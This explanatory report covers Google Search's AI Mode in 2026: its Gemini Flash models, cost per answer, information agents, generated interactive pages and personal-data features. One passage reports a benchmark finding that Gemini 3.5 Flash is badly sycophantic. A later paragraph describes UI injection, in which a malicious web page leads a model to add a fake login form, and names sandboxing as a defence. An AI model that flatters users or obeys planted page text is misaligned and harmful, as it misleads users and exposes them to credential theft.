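Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default model in AI Mode on the day of the overhaul. It appears to have remained the default until November 12, 2026, when Google replaced it with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google has added several other models to AI Mode since May, but only for subscribers. Google has told investors that the cost of an answer is falling, but it has not given an amount.

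### Why Search runs on a Flash model

Google's Flash models are its smallest and fastest, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Search was already using one before the overhaul. In December 2025, Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default in AI Mode worldwide, promising Gemini 3's reasoning "at the speed you expect of Search".

That speed is a severe constraint. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 300 words of English come to roughly 400 tokens. Citing Pichai's keynote, handyai (2026) reports in *Model Drop* that Gemini 3.5 Flash writes about 289 tokens a second. At that rate, a 300-word answer takes about 1.4 seconds. *Gemini 3.5*, Google's launch post, says the model is four times as fast as other frontier models, so a typical rival would need five or six seconds. Users can start reading before the answer is complete,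 but they first have to wait while Search looks things up and the model reasons.

The other constraint is volume. AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users, who can use it for free and tend to ask long questions, and query fan-out adds to the text the model must process for each answer. A larger model would make it more expensive to process that text and generate the answer, when Google was already short of chips.

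Google also had no new Pro model in May, so the realistic alternative was the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but in early September its website still listed the model as "coming soon". Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates because they were not enough of an improvement over Flash.

### What Gemini 3.5 Flash could do

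The new Flash model beat 3.1 Pro on several tests of coding and agent work. Google reported that Flash scored 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, and 83.6% on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of outside software tools. These skills matter for the agents and custom-built pages that Google was adding to Search.

Gemini 3 Flash is the more relevant comparison because it is the model that Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 65.1%, according to figures from Google in PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini Flash prices as 3.6 uses 17% fewer output tokens* (2026). That is a large improvement for one generation, but an ordinary search hardly uses this skill.

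The model did worse than 3.1 Pro on some other tests. It scored 40.2% against 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On a test of recalling details from a text of about 128,000 tokens, it scored 77.3% against 84.9%, according to DataNorth's *Google Releases Gemini 3.5 Flash*. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, found that it did much worse on other people's benchmarks than on the ones Google listed. He called it "catastrophically bad" on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. That may be the most worrying result for Search, because people often phrase a question to suggest the answer they expect.

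Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, or nearly 800,000 words, which is the most text the model can take in at once. The model can write up to 65,536 tokens in reply. These limits are for developers, and Google may set lower ones in Search. The extracts used for a typical answer would fill only a small part of the window, so weak recall over long texts probably matters more when a user attaches a long document.

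Search also suits a small model better than other uses do, because the index supplies most of the facts. Willison, who read Google's developer documentation, writes in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that the model's training data ends in January 2025, while handyai gives January 2026. The difference matters little for current facts, which the model gets from search results.

In *Google's AI Mode model knows little on its own*, the search marketing firm DEJAN describes a small test of this that it ran in November on Gemini 4 Hydrogen. When the model had to describe DEJAN from memory, it guessed from the firm's web address and named none of its products. When it had search results or the firm's home page to read, it described the firm correctly. DEJAN is obscure enough that a much larger model might also have failed the memory test, but the second result shows that a model that reads well can answer questions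 about things it never learned.

### From Gemini 3.5 to Gemini 4

Google released new models faster than it changed the free default. The table covers AI Mode from the overhaul to early December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got it in AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Everyone, as the default |
| July 21 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not announced for Search |
| July 21 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No one by choice; Google sends it some questions |
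| Mid-August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers |
| September 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers |
| Early November | Gemini 4 Carbon | AI Ultra subscribers, then AI Pro by mid-November |
| November 12 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone, as the default |
| December 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers |

Google put Gemini 3.6 Flash, a more economical version of 3.5 Flash, in the Gemini app and its developer tools. The only model it named for Search that day was Flash-Lite, a cheaper tier that writes about 350 tokens a second. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Brings Gemini 3.7 Flash To AI Mode In Search* that the next model, 3.7 Flash, was for subscribers. When 3.8 Flash followed less than three weeks later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Gemini 3.8 Flash In AI Mode* (2026) said that one might expect 3.7 to become free, "but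 not yet". So people who didn't pay seem to have stayed on 3.5 Flash for nearly six months and then moved straight to Hydrogen.

*Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced the change for users worldwide. *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Google called it the biggest model upgrade to Search yet. Google promised better handling of typos and multi-part questions, more images and comparison tables, and a fan-out that would lead to "a broader range of helpful links". It made these claims about its own product without giving a measure of how much broader the range had become.

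A given answer may not come from the default model. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports that Rajan Patel, a Google vice president of engineering for Search, said in July that Google would send some searches to Flash-Lite, depending on what the user asked. This lets Google save its more expensive models for questions that need them. A user who gets a Flash-Lite answer isn't necessarily worse off than before, since Flash-Lite scored 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified, well above Gemini 3 Flash, the previous winter's default.

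Gemini 3 became the default model for AI Overviews worldwide in January 2026. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google began using Hydrogen for the hardest AI Overview questions in November. Another model presumably writes the easier ones, so someone who reads an overview and then types a follow-up may switch models without knowing it.

### Different answers for free and paying users

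Before AI Mode, users could not pay Google for better search results. Subscribers can now open the "plus" menu and choose a model that free users can't use. *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the menu presents Hydrogen as the everyday choice, Neon as best for more thorough analysis and Carbon as best for the hardest tasks.

The choice probably makes little difference for many searches. Hydrogen should be able to find a karaoke bar's opening hours as well as Carbon can. The gap is likely wider for a question such as which of four pension plans suits a couple with different retirement dates, where the model has to track and compare many conditions. Subscribers have to select the stronger model themselves, so those who don't presumably get the same default as everyone else.

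Paying for another model does not guarantee a better answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Gemini 3.8 Flash Not Link / Citation Friendly?* (2026) reported that in September the search consultants Gagan Ghotra and Glenn Gabe posted AI Mode answers from 3.8 Flash that contained no links. Their screenshots don't show how common the problem was, but an answer without links is harder to check and sends no visitors to the websites behind it. When Google brought Neon to subscribers in December, Stein highlighted its "links to the web", according to Schwartz's *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (2026).

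In mid-November Google removed the name of the Gemini model in use from AI Mode's header, leaving only the words "AI Mode". Patel confirmed that the removal was intentional but said Google was "thinking through the right way to bring back an indicator". He also confirmed that Carbon, until then available only to Ultra subscribers, had reached Pro subscribers. Schwartz (2026) reported both changes in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*.

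The missing label is a minor nuisance for most users but a bigger problem for anyone who studies AI Mode. Two people comparing screenshots of conflicting answers can no longer tell from the header whether they used the same model. A test of AI Mode's accuracy on a free account in October most likely measured 3.5 Flash, and the same test in December would measure Hydrogen. Researchers need to record the date, account type and selected model, and even then they can't see how Google routed each question.

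### What an answer costs

In April 2026 Pichai said Google had cut the cost of "core AI responses" by more than 30% since it upgraded AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3, and he credited improvements in hardware and engineering. In July he said the cost of AI Mode responses had fallen in the second quarter to its lowest level since launch.

Both statements are relative and give no amount in cents, and the second has no percentage either. Only the first covers AI Overviews. The 30% seems to be measured from the cost of running Gemini 3 when it was new, so it doesn't show whether Gemini 3 was cheaper or more expensive to run than the model before it.

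Google's total spending on answers can rise even when the cost per answer falls. If the cost per answer falls by 30% while the number of answers doubles, Google spends 40% more. AI Mode's queries more than doubled every quarter in its first year, so its total cost probably rose.

Developer prices give a rough idea of the scale of the cost. Google charged outside developers $1.50 for every million tokens that 3.5 Flash read and $9 for every million it wrote, DataNorth reported. That was three times the price of Gemini 3 Flash, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. The table applies developer prices to an invented but plausible answer. The model reads 10,000 tokens of extracts and instructions and writes 1,000, including reasoning that the user doesn't see. The price for Hydrogen comes from Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026).

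| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Price of the example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | 0.8 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 | 2.4 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.55 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | 1.1 cents |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | 2.25 cents |

At these prices, a billion such answers would cost $24 million from 3.5 Flash and $5.5 million from Flash-Lite, which gives Google a reason to route some questions to the cheaper model. Google's own cost is probably lower than the developer price, which presumably includes a profit, but these figures leave out the cost of the searches themselves.

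The prices seem inconsistent with Pichai's second statement. Google moved AI Mode to a model with triple the developer price in the middle of the second quarter, yet the cost of an AI Mode response reached its low that same quarter. PPC Land describes each change of model in Search as a step toward speed and lower unit cost, which does not fit the price rise in May.

The most likely explanation is that the price Google charges developers is a poor guide to what Google spends. Google may have raised the price because developers would pay it, while better chips and software made the model cheaper to run. It can also limit how much the model reasons before answering a search. Flash-Lite can't have contributed, because it arrived in Search three weeks after the quarter ended.

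The cost of an answer depends as much on how much the model writes as on the price per token. Future AGI (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, spent 5.5 times as much running its full set of tests on 3.5 Flash as on Gemini 3 Flash. The price per token only tripled, so the newer model must have used nearly twice as many tokens. Shao describes a similar result for 3.8 Flash, which cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash at the same token prices because it wrote more and took more steps.

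This may be one reason Google kept 3.8 Flash for subscribers, even though its introductory price per token was at most half that of 3.5 Flash. A model that works longer on each question uses more chip time, and a billion free users would multiply the difference. Google may also have wanted to give people a reason to subscribe.

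## How do information agents watch the web for a user?

Information agents watch the web for changes a user has asked about. Google made them available to AI Ultra subscribers in June 2026 and began opening them to everyone on September 28. It has explained what the agents are for but has published little about how they work, and no one appears to have tested them systematically.

### From instruction to update

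The user sets up an agent by typing a request into AI Mode. Westfield's *How to use Google's new information agents* (2026), a copy of a TechCrunch guide, gives an example request that begins "keep me updated on" and suggests using agents to follow a company's share price and earnings, flight prices, the job market or local traffic. Since September, Search has also suggested tasks while people are searching, so someone who looks up sold-out shoes might get an offer to watch for new stock.

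The agents watch websites, social posts and Google's own live data. In September Robby Stein, the Google vice president in charge of Search products, added forums to the list, as well as the Shopping Graph, Google's database of more than 60 billion products.

Stein promised updates "the moment new info is available", which must mean the moment Google learns of it. The delay between a change and Google learning of it probably varies by source. Google can see a fall in a share price almost at once in its finance data, but it sees a change on a small website only when it next fetches the page. Google has not said whether the agents fetch pages themselves or search its index, as ordinary searches do.

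Using the index would take much less computing power. If ten million people each had one agent that checked the web every hour, Google would have to run 240 million checks a day, most of which would find nothing. It could instead let its ordinary ranking systems pick out new pages on each subject and use a Gemini model only to read those. This is speculation, but Google was short of chips when it announced the agents, so it had good reason to limit its use of the model.

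Google has also not said whether a check that an agent runs in the background counts as a search in the totals it reports to investors. If it does, agents could raise those totals without anyone typing more questions. Agents probably contributed little to the record growth in the third quarter, because Google opened them to free users only two days before the quarter ended.

Once the agent finds something new, the model has to decide whether it matters. In its post, Google said only that the agents "intelligently reason across information". In one of Google's examples, a user wants to know as soon as a favorite athlete announces a sneaker collaboration. Dozens of sites may report the same announcement, after weeks of rumors. To avoid sending duplicate notifications, the agent needs a record of what it has already sent. It also has to decide whether a credible rumor is worth interrupting the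 user.

The user receives the update through the Google app as a written summary with links. Google also promised "the ability to take action" from an update but did not list the actions. When a product is back in stock, the obvious action is to buy it, which Search's separate shopping tools handle.

### What an agent can check about an apartment

Google's post did not list any requirements for its apartment example, so those in this table are invented.

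| Requirement | Can the agent check it from the listing? | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two bedrooms | Usually | The second "bedroom" is a windowless study |
| At most $2,400 a month | Usually | The rent leaves out parking and fees |
| Free from August 1 | Usually | Someone has taken the apartment but the listing is still up |
| Allows a large dog | Sometimes | The weight limit appears only in the lease |
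| 30 minutes from work by train | Only with the address and travel data | The listing names a neighborhood but no street |
| Quiet | Hardly ever | The only evidence is the landlord's description |
| A landlord who makes repairs promptly | No | Online reviews concern a different building |

The first three requirements are numbers or dates that most listings include. People normally find out about the last two by visiting the apartment or talking to a tenant. The agent could look for indirect evidence of noise, such as a main road on the map, but it can't listen for noise from the upstairs neighbors. A useful update would separate the requirements the agent had confirmed from those the user still needed to ask about. Google has not said whether its updates do this.

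An agent can miss a suitable apartment because Google can't access the listing, such as one posted in a private group or on a site that blocks Google's crawler. In a fast rental market, it can also find the listing after the apartment is gone. False alerts can come from outdated listings, scams, or the same apartment advertised again with new photos. The model may also misread a page. Google's help page for AI Mode warns that it may "misinterpret web content or miss context".

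When a listing leaves out a detail the user cares about, the agent has to risk one of the two kinds of error. If the listing doesn't mention dogs, a strict agent rejects it and may miss a good apartment, while a lenient one sends it and may waste the user's time. The better choice depends on the user. Someone who has to move in two weeks will probably put up with more false alerts than someone who is curious about the market.

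Even a small error rate can produce many false alerts, because most listings are unsuitable. Suppose 400 apartments come onto the market in a week and four meet every requirement. An agent that rejects 99% of the other 396 still lets about four through. If it finds three of the four good ones, the user gets about seven notifications, of which four are wrong.

The user can see those four mistakes and tighten the request. The missed apartment is harder to discover, because the user would have to keep searching by hand, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary. People may therefore judge an agent mainly by its false alerts and put too much trust in one that sends few alerts.

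### How agents differ from Google Alerts

Google has offered a simpler kind of monitoring, Google Alerts, since 2003. The user enters a search term, and Google emails them a list of new pages that contain it, as How-To Geek explains. GUST's *Google Alerts*, a guide from a university in Kuwait, lists settings that include language, region, type of site and number of results. Users can get results as Google finds them, once a day or once a week.

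An alert for "two-bedroom apartment Oakland" might return a news story about rising rents, because it contains the right words, and miss an advertisement for a "2BR flat". The alert also has no good way to apply a price limit or a rule about dogs. Popular Science's *7 essential Google Alerts you need to set up right now* says users may need trial and error to avoid getting too many results or none. An agent should do much better, since a language model can recognize different words for the same thing and check each listing against several conditions.

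Alerts still has some advantages. Users can more easily understand why a page appeared in an email, because the page contains their term. Alerts also sends links without writing its own summaries, so it can't misreport what a page says. Keyword matching is probably enough for someone who wants every mention of an unusual surname or a small company, and a model that decides which mentions matter could leave out one the user wanted.

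The Westfield guide calls the agents the next evolution of Google Alerts, but Google did not immediately retire Alerts. In August 2026, its index of Search help articles still included "Create an alert".

### The rollout and its limits

Google had promised the agents to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers for the summer, but the June 12 release covered only Ultra. Search Engine Roundtable quoted Stein as saying Google would "expand to more people this summer". Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With Information Agents* pointed out that he gave no date for Pro subscribers and did not say whether free users would get the feature.

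Pro subscribers got access sometime before September 28, when Stein wrote that both groups had been using it and that Google was now "rolling it out to everyone globally". Schwartz (2026), in *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All*, cautioned that some people might not see it immediately. In his announcement, Stein replaced the word "agents" with "info monitoring capabilities". He also chose more ordinary examples than the sneaker launch, such as new restaurants nearby, holiday activities for children and price drops.

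The free release came a few days after the end of summer, but it reached far more people than Google had promised in May. Information agents went from the most expensive subscription to general availability in three and a half months.

While the feature was for subscribers, Google's AI Mode help page did not mention information agents in June, and its index of help articles had no entry for them in August. Neither page gave a maximum number of agents, how often they check the web or which subjects they won't monitor. Google may have set limits since it opened the feature to everyone. It already had daily limits on the use of Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode, which could change with demand and the user's subscription, and limiting agents that run for months would make just as much sense.

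According to the AI Mode page, people who turn off their search history can't return to earlier conversations. Google has to store an agent's instructions somewhere, so these users may have to turn history on to use an agent, though the page doesn't cover this.

Hands-on evidence is scarce, and there don't seem to be any detailed reviews in which a named tester says what they asked an agent to watch and what it sent them. Schwartz and Search Engine Journal reported the launches from Stein's posts and did not describe running agents themselves. Google's examples show what the feature is meant to do, but not how often it misses something.

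A reviewer could test an agent by asking it to watch for apartments, checking the main listing sites by hand every day for a month, and counting the suitable listings that the agent found, missed or reported late. Running a Google Alert for the same search would show how much the language model adds. The reviewer would also need to record the test dates, since Google changed AI Mode's default model in November and may have changed the one behind the agents too.

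### What monitoring means for websites

Someone looking for an apartment might once have opened the same listing site every morning for six weeks. With an agent, that person may visit only when something suitable appears, or not at all if the summary answers the question. The site then loses most of the visits on which it could have shown advertising. (How far AI answers reduce visits in general is a separate question.)

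Search Engine Journal noted that the updates contain links and could still bring visitors, but Stein had not explained how agents choose which sources to include. Sites that publish new facts first may do better than sites that people visit out of habit. A local paper that reports a restaurant opening could reach readers who would not have searched for it that day.

How often agents visit a site depends on whether they use Google's index or fetch pages live. If they use the index, many agents could rely on a single visit by Googlebot, Google's ordinary crawler, without adding traffic to the site. Live fetching could send the site repeated requests on behalf of people who never open it.

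Google's agents identify themselves on some live visits to web pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) reported in March that Google had introduced Google-Agent, a name its agents give when they request a page to "navigate the web and perform actions upon user request". Google's list of such visitors gives Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser, as an example, but does not mention information agents. Agents may therefore be using a site's pages even if its owner finds no visits from Google-Agent.

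Any program can identify itself as Google-Agent, so Google publishes the ranges of internet addresses that the real one uses. It has also been testing web-bot-auth, a protocol that lets a bot prove its identity with a cryptographic signature.

Google-Agent belongs to a group of tools that generally ignore robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages. Google's reason is that a user requested the visit. That makes sense when someone asks an agent to open a page now, as they would in a browser. It is less convincing for a standing instruction, where one request in June could lead to hundreds of visits by December. If information agents fetch pages live, site owners would have a reasonable case for treating them as crawlers.

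Google's Search Console reports on AI features count impressions, which Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* defines as the number of times an AI feature showed a user a link to the site. They don't count how often agents read the site. Google added the reports in June, as it announced in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). It started with some site owners in the United Kingdom, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, and Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported on September 1 that all sites had access.

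According to Search Engine Roundtable, John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, said that a hidden link counts only once the user reveals it. By that rule, a notification that someone reads on a locked phone and dismisses would probably not count, even if it contained a fact from the site.

Suppose an agent fetches a listing page 200 times and links to it in three updates. The user opens two of the updates and clicks the link in one. If updates follow the same rules as other AI Mode answers, Search Console would show two impressions and one click. The 200 fetches would appear only in the site's own server logs.

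*Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported on December 1 that site owners could now see clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google has not announced a separate figure for information agents, so a listing site still can't tell whether a visitor from AI Mode had just asked a question or had been waiting six weeks for an agent to find an apartment.

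## How does Search write an interactive page or a small app on request?

Someone who asks Search how a mechanical watch works may get a small program along with the written answer. A Gemini model writes the program for that one question, and the user's browser runs it. The program might show the gears turning and include a slider for winding the mainspring. The web already has pages like this, but only on subjects that someone thought were worth hours of work.

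Google calls a generative interface "generative UI" (user interface). Such an interface deals with one question, so it doesn't matter much if it disappears afterwards. A mini app, such as a fitness tracker, has to save the user's entries and still work a week later. Generative interfaces were widely available by December 2026, but Google does not seem to have released mini apps yet.

### How the model builds a page

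*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research post, outlined the method when the feature first appeared. A paper also called *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) gave the details. The system gives a Gemini model web search and other tools, a long set of standing instructions, and small programs that repair its code. It produces a single web page that uses JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, for the parts that move or calculate.

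The paper includes sample instructions of about 3,000 words from an early prototype. Under these instructions, the model first decides what kind of interactive page would suit the question and whether it needs to look anything up. It then plans the content, runs its searches and lists about a dozen possible features. It drops any that seem weak or that it couldn't verify, then writes the code.

The instructions favor interactivity even where a sentence would be enough. For example, if someone asks the time, the model should build a working clock. When the researchers removed this "core philosophy" and its examples from the instructions, people rated the resulting pages lower than pages made with a minimal prompt.

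The model writes an address for each picture on the page, and the browser fetches the picture from a server when the page opens. The address leads to an image search for a named person and to an image generator for a generic scene. This is efficient, but the model may never process the picture itself, in which case it can't detect a photo of the wrong person.

Finally, the repair programs fix broken styling and badly formed text, insert the keys needed for services such as Google Maps, and add code that detects errors in the user's browser. Google may have changed any of these steps for Search.

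### What Antigravity contributes

TechInformed reported that Google introduced Antigravity, its platform for coding agents, alongside Gemini 3 in November 2025. An agent on such a platform can typically write code, run it, read the error message and try again. The published research system uses its repair programs for that last step.

In May, Google said it was bringing "the power of Google Antigravity" into Search but did not say which parts. The method Leviathan and colleagues published doesn't include Antigravity, so Search can probably write a one-off page without it.

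The prototype's instructions forbid the page to store anything in the browser, so a workout tracker built that way would lose every workout when the user closed it. The model also rewrites the entire page after each follow-up request. These limits are acceptable for a diagram of a watch, but a mini app needs somewhere to keep the user's entries, a way to refresh its data, and a way to change the code without losing what the user has typed. Google has not described how it will provide these.

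Antigravity, Google's coding tool, has spread outside Search. In October, Li (2026) reported in *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS* that Google had added it to the Gemini app for Mac computers. Two days later, Schoon (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity* that AI Pro subscribers were getting a newer model in the tool. A subscriber who doesn't want to wait for mini apps could probably build a tracker in Antigravity, though as a separate coding project outside Search.

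### A fitness tracker, part by part

The fitness tracker in Google's announcement could include exercise routines, mapped routes and a calorie spreadsheet, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The table groups the contents of such a tracker by their probable source. The grouping is inferred from published descriptions, since nobody outside Google seems to have used the tracker.

| Part of the tracker | Probable source | How it could go wrong |
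|---|---|---|
| Weather for Saturday's run | Live data | The forecast changes after the last refresh |
| A 5-kilometer route | Live maps, with the model choosing the route | The path is unlit or closed |
| Nearby gyms | Live listings and reviews | The reviews are old |
| Distance run and body weight | The user | The user mistypes a number |
| Weekly training plan | The model's own knowledge, perhaps with a search | The plan increases the distance too quickly |
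| Calories burned | A formula in the code, applied to the user's entries | The formula or a unit is wrong |

The calorie column is the hardest part for the user to judge. A common estimate multiplies body weight in kilograms by hours of exercise and by a number for intensity, which is about 10 for a brisk run, so someone who weighs 70 kilograms burns about 350 calories in half an hour of brisk running. An American user would probably enter the same weight as 154 pounds. If the code didn't convert it to kilograms, the tracker would report 770 calories.

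The page would still appear to work, since the spreadsheet would add up and the chart would rise after every run. But a user who ate an extra 770 calories to make up for each run would be eating 420 too many. Fresh data on the weather and the route would not correct the error, and might make the tracker seem more reliable than it was.

### How people rated the generated pages

Leviathan and colleagues tested their system on two sets of prompts. They drew 100 at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and discarded eight. They chose another 100 themselves to represent what people ask when looking for information, including "Marie Curie", "Which phone is the best?" and "is 897 prime?"

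For each prompt, the researchers compared the generated page with a page made by a hired web developer, the top Google result, and two versions of an ordinary chatbot answer, one with headings and other formatting and one in plain text. Human raters saw two of these results at a time and chose the one they preferred, or neither. Two raters judged each result.

| Generated page compared with | LMArena prompts: preferred generated page / alternative | Information prompts: preferred generated page / alternative |
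|---|---|---|
| Hired developer's page | 35.3% / 50.0% | 30.0% / 55.5% |
| Top Google result | 90.0% / 6.7% | 73.5% / 19.0% |
| Formatted chatbot answer | 82.8% / 13.9% | 90.5% / 6.5% |
| Plain-text answer | 97.0% / 3.0% | 95.5% / 3.5% |

The remaining judgments were neutral. According to the paper, the generated pages were at least comparable to the developers' pages in half of cases. That is true of the LMArena prompts if ties count, but the same calculation gives 44.5% for the information prompts, which are closer to what people type into Search.

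The developers also worked under tight limits. Google's researchers hired them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and paid $100 to $130 per page. Each page took three to five hours. The developers could use AI tools. A bank's mortgage calculator, which a team may have improved for years, would be harder to beat than these pages.

The usability expert Jakob Nielsen welcomed the study in *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro* and summed it up as a 90% preference for AI-generated design "over best websites". That overstates the result, because the top search result isn't necessarily the best website, and raters preferred the developers' pages to the generated ones. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* points out that the LMArena prompts resemble chatbot requests more than searches. One of the paper's examples asks for a memory game with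 funny faces made from the user's own pictures, which no existing website could have matched. The 73.5% figure is therefore the better guide to Search, although it comes from prompts that Google's own researchers selected.

The raters also saw finished pages, so they never had to wait the minute or two that generating one often took. Letting people use a page while the rest of it loads cuts the wait by about half, but someone who needs a unit converter could still open an existing one, use it and leave before the generated version was ready. The study doesn't show how many raters would still have preferred the generated page after waiting for it.

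Search has presumably become faster since then. Google promised custom tools "at the speed of Search" when it upgraded the default model in November 2026, according to Newsroom America, but it did not say how many seconds they would take. At the 289 tokens a second reported for Gemini 3.5 Flash, writing 10,000 tokens of code for a page would take about 35 seconds. Google could avoid the wait for popular subjects by storing a finished visual and showing it to everyone, though it has not said it does this.

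The research system used Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Search normally runs on a smaller model. This difference may matter less than one would expect, because when the researchers tried older models, pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost as well as pages from 2.5 Pro, and the two were practically level on the information prompts. The age of the model made a bigger difference. On the LMArena prompts, 29% of results from Gemini 2.0 Flash contained output errors, while the researchers reported none for either 2.5 model or for Gemini 3. Leviathan and colleagues caution that coding errors can still occur.

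### When the formula is wrong

None of these results shows whether the pages were correct. A rater comparing two answers to "is 897 prime?" could prefer the one with the more attractive number puzzle, even if it got the answer wrong. (897 is 3 times 299, so it isn't prime.) Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge "occasional inaccuracies" in the output without giving a rate.

A wrong formula in a generated calculator can be very hard to notice. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* reports that Google has demonstrated a mortgage calculator in AI Mode. For a 30-year loan of $300,000 at 6%, American lenders normally divide the annual rate by 12, which gives a monthly payment of $1,798.65. Canadian fixed-rate mortgages normally compound interest twice a year, which gives $1,784.47. If the calculator used the American formula for a Canadian, the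 sliders would still work and the payment would be only $14.18 too high, so the user would have no obvious reason to check it.

The prototype's safeguards mostly address problems other than incorrect calculations. Its instructions require the model to search for facts about people, places and events, and to show only claims that the results support. Where outside data doesn't apply, they allow "realistic, self-contained data/logic", which could include a formula from the model's memory. The paper lists nine examples of repair programs, none of which tests whether a calculation is right. One keeps the code working by removing citations that the model has mistakenly written into the JavaScript, so a formula there would have no source.

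Google warns on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check the links. A link can confirm an interest rate, but it doesn't show how the app's code uses that rate. Testing the app on a case with a known answer, such as a loan the user already has, is safer than asking AI Mode which formula it used, because the model might describe the correct formula even if the code contains another.

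There don't seem to be any published tests of how often Search's generated tools calculate the wrong result. Research on generated interfaces has mostly asked whether people like them. In *AlignUI* (2026), more than 70 participants rated interfaces as closer to their preferences when data on users' preferences had guided the model. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) tried using AI models as judges, which would make testing cheaper, but they agreed with human raters only 69% of the time. Both the AI and human judges rated qualities such as how easy an interface was to learn, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that its formulas were right.

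Calculators would be fairly simple to test, since many have a known correct answer. A researcher could request the same calculator a hundred times in different words, because the model may write different code each time, then enter identical numbers and count the wrong results. Simulations are harder to test. An animated watch, for example, can show the hands moving correctly while the gears behind them have impossible ratios.

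Generated pages also carry a security risk. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* warns developers about "UI injection", which starts with prompt injection, where a model treats text it is reading as an instruction. For example, a malicious web page might cause the model to add a false login form to the result. One defense is to run the generated page in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the browser that keeps its code from reaching the surrounding page. The prototype's instructions forbid the model from writing code that reaches outside its own page, but a model can fail to follow instructions, so the browser has to enforce the limit as well. A sandbox also can't stop a user from typing a password into a convincing form.

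### What had reached users by December 2026

Generative interfaces first appeared in AI Mode on November 18, 2025, six months before the overhaul. The feature was for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, who had to select "Thinking" from the model menu. The research post confirms the subscription requirement, on which Search Engine Journal's two articles disagree.

Verma (2026), in *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search*, announced on August 19 that generative interfaces had launched worldwide in English in AI Mode and were beginning to appear in AI Overviews. A search for "ph scale" could now produce an interactive scale in the overview, and a follow-up question in AI Mode could place citrus fruits on it. Google thus kept its promise of a free summer release, at least for English searches in AI Mode. Search Engine Journal reported that the rollout in AI Overviews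 would take some more weeks.

The language limit may have ended with the November model upgrade. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search* (Sood, 2026) reported that people could expect interactive tools in all the languages AI Mode supports. But Newsroom America's summary of the same announcement mentions those languages only in connection with better understanding of what people ask.

Most users will probably see a custom layout more often than a working tool. Search Engine Journal reported in August that the model usually produces a layout and adds a tool or simulation only when it determines that one would help. Google had not said which questions trigger these tools and simulations or how often they appear.

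Google promised mini apps to American subscribers "in the coming months". They were still a preview when Search Engine Journal discussed them in late August, and Google does not appear to have announced a launch by early December, more than six months after the promise.

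## What does Search do with a user's Gmail, Photos and Calendar?

Someone who has turned on Personal Intelligence can ask AI Mode "What should I pack for my trip?" without naming the destination. AI Mode looks for the trip in the user's Gmail, may check old vacation photos, and combines what it finds with information from the web. Google can save some of this private data in the user's search history and train AI models on summaries of it. Since October 2026, Google's privacy policy has also allowed Search to use the data for ads.

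### How private data gets into an answer

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper, describes the system behind the feature, which Google built for both the Gemini app and Search. Gemini 3, the model Google used at launch, can take in about a million tokens at once, and the main difficulty is that one person's emails and photos often exceed that many times over. For each question, the system therefore searches the connected apps and gives the model only the pieces that seem relevant, a method Google calls "context packing".

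The search relies partly on dense retrieval, which compares texts by meaning instead of by exact words. A question about a "trip" can therefore return an email headed "Your flight to O'Hare", even if the email never uses the word "trip".

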